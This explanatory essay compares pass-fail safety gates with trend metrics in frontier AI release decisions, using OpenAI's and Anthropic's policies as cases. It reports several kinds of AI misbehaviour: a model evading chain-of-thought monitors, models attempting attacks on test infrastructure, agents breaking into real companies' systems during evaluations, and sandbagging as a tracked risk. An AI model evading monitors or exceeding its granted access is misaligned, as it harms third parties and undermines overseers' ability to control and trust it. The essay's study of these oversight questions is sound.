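# Pass-fail safety gates and trend metrics in AI release decisions

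## What a release decision is and what the two approaches ask

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a new model available, to whom, and on what conditions. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the decision depends partly on safety, because a model that is good at biology or at finding software flaws may also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network.

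Developers can decide whether to release a model in two broad ways. One is to set a pass-fail gate, a point that a model may pass only if it meets a criterion the developer fixed in advance. The other is to use a trend metric, a quantity the developer measures in the same way at successive times or releases so that people can see its level, direction and rate of change.

Developers sometimes hold models back. In a November 2026 essay, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

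### The steps, in order

The work starts with capability tests, in which testers give the model tasks from the areas that worry them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the most common areas. Seven of the twelve policies also address elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance in a test. Elicitation can mean better instructions, repeated attempts or extra training. Much of the effort goes into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that cannot break into a test server through a chat window alone may be able to once a harness lets it run code and keep notes, so a test score always measures the model and the harness together.

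The testers compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or not release the model. A dangerous model can pass (a false pass), perhaps because the elicitation was weak, and a safe model can fail (a false fail).

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model Astra had reached the level of cyber ability that the company labels Critical. According to *Path to Astra*, this meant that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

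OpenAI could still release the model after it crossed the threshold, but the company then had to choose safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Examples are a filter against misuse, a limit on who gets access, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level above it, safeguards must also be in place during development. The wording may change, as the company was preparing a new version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI made the model less willing to comply with harmful cyber requests and planned to offer it to a limited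 group. An OpenAI vice president conceded that the extra measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

People then try to get round the safeguards, because a filter that looks sensible on paper may fail when a request is rephrased. OpenAI publishes its evidence on safeguards in a dedicated report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, looks for paired thresholds, one for the indicator of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. It also expects a developer to justify why the remaining risk is tolerable when a model has crossed the danger threshold but the safeguards meet theirs. That seems the right demand, since a strong filter does not automatically make a dangerous model's risk tolerable.

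This step also suits a non-regression test, which checks that a new model is no worse than its predecessor on a given measure. If the filter stopped 99 of 100 attacks on the old model, it should stop at least 99 of the same 100 on the new one.

The developer uses both sets of results to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with inherent risk, the risk before any mitigation. If the residual risk is too high, established practice is to add safeguards and assess again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or the developer abandons the release.

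*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives a worked example. A developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse requests for help with weapons. Some harmful requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The feedback training may also have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and the developer may decide to accept that.

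Every number in this chain is uncertain, so a careful developer keeps a safety margin between the measured level and the level it thinks is dangerous. If it believes that a score of 60 on some test marks real danger and stops any model that scores above 50, its margin is at least ten points. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that accounts for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and safeguards that users evade or switch off. They also find that companies often leave the margin out.

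Someone must then sign off on the release. In other safety-critical industries, the "risk owner" either accepts the residual risk or spends more to lower it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

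The people who sign off on a release may read a safety case or a risk report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, but for AI they are still mostly an ambition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in those industries. A risk report is a broader, periodic document in which a developer assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decisions. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, independently of individual model releases.

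Release comes in several forms. An internal release gives the model to the developer's own staff. A limited release gives it to chosen outsiders, and a general release to more or less anyone who signs up. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A mistake is therefore much more serious in some forms than in others, and the same model might reasonably be approved for one form but not another.

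Developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies make that choice than about public launches. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users. A release therefore usually involves several decisions, each of which may have its own gate.

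After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and how the model behaves, looking for signs that a safeguard has failed. Monitoring mainly detects problems. It lowers risk only if someone acts on a signal in time, by sending a case to a human reviewer, cutting off a user or rolling the system back. The developer should also use the findings in the next estimate of residual risk and add them to the data used for trend metrics.

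### Two invented series

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the approaches. Suppose two developers put the same 1,000 requests to each new model, with its safeguards switched on, and measure the percentage of outputs that are harmful. The gate is 5%, and they do not release a model with a higher rate. Series A consists of four successive models from one developer, and series B consists of three from the other.

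| Model | Harmful output | Gate at 5% | Change from predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1% | pass | none to compare |
| A2 | 2% | pass | doubled |
| A3 | 4% | pass | doubled |
| A4 | 8% | fail | doubled |
| B1 | 7% | fail | none to compare |
| B2 | 6% | fail | down 1 point |
| B3 | 5.5% | fail | down 0.5 points |

Anyone who looks only at the verdicts in series A sees three passes and then a failure, by which time the fourth model is already built and customers may be waiting for it. Plotting the rates shows after A3 that one more doubling would put the next model at 8%, well over the limit. That gives the developer a full release's notice, enough to start work on better safeguards or change the training plan. The forecast assumes that the doubling will continue, and two doublings are weak evidence for that. The verdicts alone give no warning, because the first three models would also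 have passed if their rates had been 4%, 2% and 1%.

In series B, the rate of harmful output falls with each model, but every model still fails the gate. A developer who looked only at the trend might release B3 because the rate had improved twice in a row, although B3 gives harmful output 55 times in 1,000. The improvement is also shrinking, from one percentage point to half a point. If each gain is half the one before, the rate will approach 5% but never fall below it, so a measure can keep improving without ever reaching an acceptable level.

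A strict non-regression test would fail A2, A3 and A4 and pass B2 and B3. Of the five models that have a predecessor, it agrees with the gate only on A4. The results don't contradict each other, because the gate checks whether a model is under the limit today, while the trend shows which way the rate is moving and how fast.

### What the percentages leave open

Risk is how likely some harm is and how bad it would be, and none of the percentages in the table measures it. The harmful-output rate describes how a model and its safeguards behave on one set of requests, so it isn't quite a measure of risk or of capability, which is what a model can do. If A3 receives a million such requests a month at a 4% rate, it produces 40,000 harmful outputs. A2 has a lower rate of 2%, but it produces 200,000 if it receives ten million requests. The resulting damage depends on what the outputs contain and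 who has them.

Some industries limit risk directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly limit capability instead, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls an indirect proxy for risk in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum defends this choice because AI has little accident history from which to estimate probabilities and may fail in ways nobody has seen. The defence is fair, but the proxy can mislead. Risk may fall as capability rises if the developer tightens access enough, and it may jump with no change in capability if somebody steals the weights.

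Risk can be measured as absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total risk after a release, while marginal risk is what the release adds to the risk that already exists, for example from rival models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of some AI-assisted disaster is 3% with the models already on the market and 3.1% after a new release. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, which sounds negligible, but most people would find the absolute risk of 3.1% alarming. Ten such releases would raise the total to 4%, even though no single developer's contribution looked large.

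Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic and add that developers don't agree on the baseline. Some compare a new model with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own last model, or a competitor's. Anthropic's policy allows arguments from marginal risk, but when such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the risk report.

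The most important distinction for comparing the two approaches is between a measure and a decision rule. "The rate is 4%" is a measure. "Do not release above 5%" and "do not release if the rate has doubled since the last model" are rules, and they lead to opposite decisions about A3. Even when companies agree that a model has crossed a threshold, some withhold the model or halt development, while others apply a particular set of safeguards.

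A gate must specify what happens if a model fails, but a trend metric doesn't specify a response. A developer could respond to the doubling across the four models in series A by stopping, buying better filters, mentioning it in a risk report or doing nothing. The trend determines the release decision only if someone adds a rule, such as no further release after two doublings in a row until the rate is back under 2%. If the developer writes that rule down before the next test, the trend metric becomes a gate.

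## The case for pass-fail gates

People who favour gates think developers should write down their rule before the test, so that they can't decide what a result means after seeing it. By the time a model reaches its last tests, the company has paid for the training, promised the model to customers and perhaps watched a rival launch something similar. If the tests then show that the model is better at designing pathogens than anyone expected, almost everyone involved in the release decision has a reason to find the result tolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies have "strong incentives to argue that risk estimates are acceptable in hindsight". They propose setting the limit earlier, before anyone knows which model it will stop.

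### The 2023 proposal

The idea spread among AI companies through responsible scaling policies. The fullest early argument for these policies is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests models for dangerous abilities. In such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* calls this "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a developer may build more capable models only if its test results permit it.

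In METR's bioweapons example, the developer first names the ability that would worry it, such as walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. It then names the protections a model with that ability would need: security good enough to stop anyone stealing the weights, and some mix of usage limits, monitoring and refusal training that reliably keeps users from getting help with a weapon. The developer also commits to testing for the ability regularly.

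If the ability appears before reliable limits on use are in place, the developer doesn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If the necessary security is missing, the developer protects the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until the security is in place. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to verify all this, and wanted developers not to rush changes to the policy.

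METR expected the proposal to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. The two camps disagree about how dangerous next year's models will be, but both can agree to stop if a model shows a particular ability, because each expects the tests to prove it right. This is a good argument, but it works only if the tests are reliable. METR conceded that the science of such tests was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

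METR suggested an exception for cautious developers, who might otherwise fall behind careless ones. A developer could continue past its own limit if it believed that its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The exception weakens the gate, but few companies would want to make that admission.

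### What a fixed line gives other people

Outsiders can check a fixed limit more easily than a judgement. If a developer announces that it found a 4% rate of harmful output acceptable, a critic has to redo the whole assessment to disagree. If the developer published a 5% limit last year, the critic needs only the score and some reason to trust the test. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, and that concrete standards help both a company's own staff and outside overseers. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, regard thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release at all.

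A threshold also gives staff something to work towards. METR argued that a company that must name its limits and the matching protections will learn which tests matter most and which protections it needs soonest. The Forum notes that defences against biological and cyber risks may need considerable resources and lead time.

In March 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which sits below the level it treats as critical. Newman and colleagues quote the company as saying that revisions within the next few months might reach the critical level, and that it had sped up its work on mitigations in response. In the invented series A, the verdicts gave no warning before the fourth model failed. A second, lower threshold can give some warning.

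Regulators can adopt thresholds too. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. METR hoped that voluntary policies would be practice for regulation. Companies would work out which tests to run and how often, and regulators could later borrow the methods and hire the people involved.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that can be fined for breaking their own rules also have a reason to write loose ones. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, arguing that food and drug makers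 aren't the sole judges of their products' safety either.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards under which every company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI argues that careful companies would then no longer lose ground to careless ones. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

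### Two company policies

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in 2026. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in May 2025, shows how the gate worked before then.

The policy pairs each capability threshold with required safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-2 was the baseline for all models when the policy took effect. ASL-3, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 later that month, requires deployment measures that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and security that protects the weights from theft by non-state attackers.

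| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 standards expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
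| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up | At least ASL-4 security, plus a similar written case |

Anthropic could deploy a model in two ways. It could show that the model was far enough below every threshold for ASL-2 to be enough. Or it could accept that the model had crossed a threshold, put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, test them, and confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4.

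The burden of proof matters more here than the wording of the thresholds. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model was above it, so an inconclusive test led to stronger safeguards. This makes false fails more common and false passes rarer, which seems right when a false pass could help someone build a weapon and a false fail loses some money and a few weeks.

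Anthropic allowed itself a check that took less work for its two AI research thresholds. If a model couldn't independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company could rule out both thresholds without testing for them directly.

A gate covers only the dangers that its designers have defined. The table has no row for cyberattacks, for example, because Anthropic didn't yet know where to set the threshold or what safeguards it should trigger, so it kept them under continuing assessment.

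OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. Both levels require safeguards before release, but only the Critical level also requires them during development.

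OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that don't yet qualify, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, go on a research list while the company works on ways to evaluate them. Requiring a risk to be measurable is sensible when building a gate, but it means that there is no gate for a serious danger that nobody can test for.

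OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Unlike METR's version, which would have a developer admit that its work had become unsafe, this one lets OpenAI maintain that it has barely increased the overall risk.

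### Where the thresholds come from

Neither policy starts from a figure for how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think such a figure should at least inform the choice. They call it a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

Most industries with risk thresholds use them directly, as limits that a company's risk estimate must not exceed. Many industries set two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must typically keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

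A risk threshold can also help set a capability threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. The developer uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

For example, suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 0.2%. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance. If all 20 groups can use the model, it reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance to 1.5 in 10,000. The regulator should therefore set the capability threshold at the point where the model makes a group 50% more likely to succeed.

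If safeguards keep 18 of the 20 groups away from the model, the other two could each reach a 6 in 10,000 chance before the total hit the same limit. Better safeguards therefore allow a more capable model at the same level of risk, which is the reason for pairing thresholds with safeguards.

The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If 200 groups are trying rather than 20, the first threshold drops from a 50% improvement to a 5% one. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and, for now, rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

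They also identify a weakness in the argument about motivated reasoning. A fixed limit prevents a company from raising the limit after the fact, but it gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. One remedy is for regulators to verify the estimates. Another is to split the work, so that one assessor estimates how much a model helps a group plan an attack, another how much it helps the group acquire the materials, and so on. This should make it harder for any one person to skew the total estimate.

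Someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and there is no consistent precedent to follow. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. The Forum cites this difficulty and the unreliable estimates as reasons to treat capability thresholds as a workable compromise. It sees a limited role for thresholds based on computing power as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look, since computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger.

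### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts.

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

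OpenAI acted before it had a firm result, much as Anthropic's burden of proof would have required. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered, and a significant number of workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

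OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. Days later it offered cyber defenders a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The technology site The Next Web attributes the different treatment to the models' ratings, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, which is below Critical. A model built for hacking could be released while a general-purpose one waited because the rule depended on each model's capabilities, not its purpose.

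The threshold wasn't the only reason for all of this. In July, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done in response to a test result alone.

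On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser. Once the browser opened a file, the attack could run commands on the computer.

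OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests that tempted each model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

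OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cyber work. Some of the evidence counted against release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to.

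In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The company rated this one Critical too and gave it to a small group of vetted customers, according to the broadcaster CNA. The model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the conditions of access included continuous monitoring for misaligned behaviour and restricting the riskiest tools to approved internet addresses.

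Crossing the Critical line delayed Astra and changed who could use it and for what, but it didn't prevent its release. OpenAI designed the framework to work this way.

The standard for safeguards is much less definite than the capability threshold. Experts can check whether a model breaks into a hardened browser. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a 91.5% refusal rate, backed by filters and monitors, "sufficiently minimizes" the risk from its own product, and it didn't state in its announcement what rate would have been too low.

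### The objection that thresholds are vague

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

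These results weaken what should be the strongest part of the case for gates. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", outsiders can't tell in advance which result would stop a release, or afterwards whether the company kept its promise. The company can also reinterpret "acceptable" after seeing the results, which is the motivated reasoning that a gate should prevent.

Defenders can reply that the field is young. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural when other industries have had decades of practice, and it assesses what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. METR expected outsiders to compare and criticise the first policies, and companies to improve them in response, which is roughly what SaferAI's scoring is for. But this reply gets weaker each year. METR's proposal was more than two years old when the median company scored 18%.

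A better reply is that a low score on risk tolerance partly reflects a reasonable choice. If nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack, a limit of one in a million would look precise but be no easier to check. A description of what a dangerous model can do, such as OpenAI's definition of Critical, is more useful to testers. This is a fairly good defense of vague risk tolerances, but not of vague standards for safeguards, because a company can measure how often its filters fail and could state the highest acceptable failure rate beforehand.

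Gates don't have to be this vague. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earns 20%. Uncertainty about how to estimate AI risk doesn't excuse the governance gap, because a company can decide today who has the authority to stop a release.

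## The case for tracking residual risk over time

A pass-fail verdict discards most of what the testers learned. If a developer requires a misuse filter to withstand a skilled attacker for at least eight hours, a filter that lasts nine hours and one that lasts 300 both pass. People who favour tracking residual risk would rather know how many hours the filter lasted. Tracking that number could also give early warning, as the rates did in the invented series A.

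They also doubt that a model becomes dangerous at a specific threshold. Skill at biology or hacking increases gradually, and two models on either side of a threshold may be nearly identical. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, made the fullest case for this view in a February 2026 essay on version 3 of the policy. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold early enough that models would not yet pose serious risks, but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in this kind of uncertainty for a long time.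 With a gate, they have to decide whether a model is over the threshold, but when they assess the current level of risk, they can say how unsure they are.

The other argument is that tracking residual risk makes it easier to be candid. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause, and Karnofsky felt pressure to avoid such findings, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A company writing a risk report only has to describe the current level of risk, so it can say that risk has increased without having to shut down its main business. This is plausible, but a company could still lose customers and investors over a worse rating.

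### Three jobs in one table

Karnofsky thinks the old table of thresholds and safeguards was meant to do three jobs: recommend what the whole industry would have to do to make AI safe, give Anthropic a framework for assessing risk in public, and push the company's own staff to build protections quickly. These jobs conflict. A recommendation to the industry should describe whatever safety requires, even if no company could manage it alone, but staff need a target they can hit.

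Karnofsky bases this on what happened inside Anthropic. The ASL-3 standard called for strong resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure for them. Much of the work was coordinating teams with different bosses and priorities. They had to build the classifiers into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to apply the same rules. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

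Security went less well. The company hired and built more to improve it, and limited how fast data could leave its network, which makes a model's weights harder to copy. But staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required protection against theft by sophisticated employees who already had access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. He also worries that the focus on weights distracted from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

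The next level up produced little urgency. Most people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the abilities that triggered it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

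Karnofsky concludes that targets work when they are ambitious, achievable and clearly worth hitting. He suggests that a runner will finish a 5K faster by chasing a personal record than a world record. This is a reasonable reading of the three episodes, although they all come from one company and from someone who had been pushing for the change for a year. But the best protection a company can achieve may fall well short of what would be safe. Karnofsky accepts this and doesn't believe that voluntary policies can keep risk very low. He wants the industry recommendations kept separate partly so that regulators can still see what keeping risk very low would require.

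### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It split the old table into industry recommendations, risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and dropped the general commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, organises its recommendations around four threat models, or ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: known types that a novice might make with help, and new types that would normally require a world-leading specialist. The third is automated research and development, and the fourth is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI system with access to sensitive assets might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and sabotage their work. For each, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the danger is under control, but it won't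 commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Each periodic risk report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

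Several models can come out in six months, so the policy also requires updates between reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

The report must describe the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, its safeguards, and how well they work. Anthropic must then assess the absolute risk that remains under each threat model and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant absolute risk, the company must acknowledge this even if it adds little to the risk from rival models.

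In each report, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards have changed since the last one, including temporary lapses, and reconsider its decisions to use new models internally in light of what it has learned since. This requirement does the most to turn separate reports into a record over time. It may also affect daily decisions. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky noticed that staff considering a change to the filters would point out that they'd have to explain it in the next update.

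Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. The board and the oversight trust receive it after approval. At least 200 employees get the full text, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

Outside review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent an outsider from judging the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Karnofsky defends the cautious start by arguing that a reviewer could make unreasonable criticisms that Anthropic couldn't answer without revealing secrets. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be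 somewhat lower.

The Roadmap contains public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. Another is for its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

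In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) marked as achieved its goals of launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Starting a project or writing a report doesn't by itself reduce risk. The bug bounty goal is better because it compares results. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work itself.

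If the company misses a goal, it doesn't have to delay anything. Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to be incentive enough.

### The ratings so far

Anthropic has rated misalignment risk often enough to show how a record of residual risk works. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run covering the models in use in summer 2025. Anthropic then promised similar reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It published the next report, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

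Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, reported errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed a significant danger at that level of capability, but warned that the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than for earlier models.

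| Date | Models or document | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Second risk report | Low |
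| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The rating changed in August because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth.

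In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after these disclosures. It had acknowledged in August that the evidence could still support "very low". Anthropic's choice of the worse rating when the evidence allowed either somewhat supports Karnofsky's claim about candour.

The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic rated "very low" in February. The evidence existed then, but nobody had found it. The change from "very low" to "low" therefore reflects what Anthropic learned, and the danger itself may have changed earlier or not at all. Uncertainty is a good reason to raise a risk rating, but it also means that the table doesn't reliably show how the danger changed over time.

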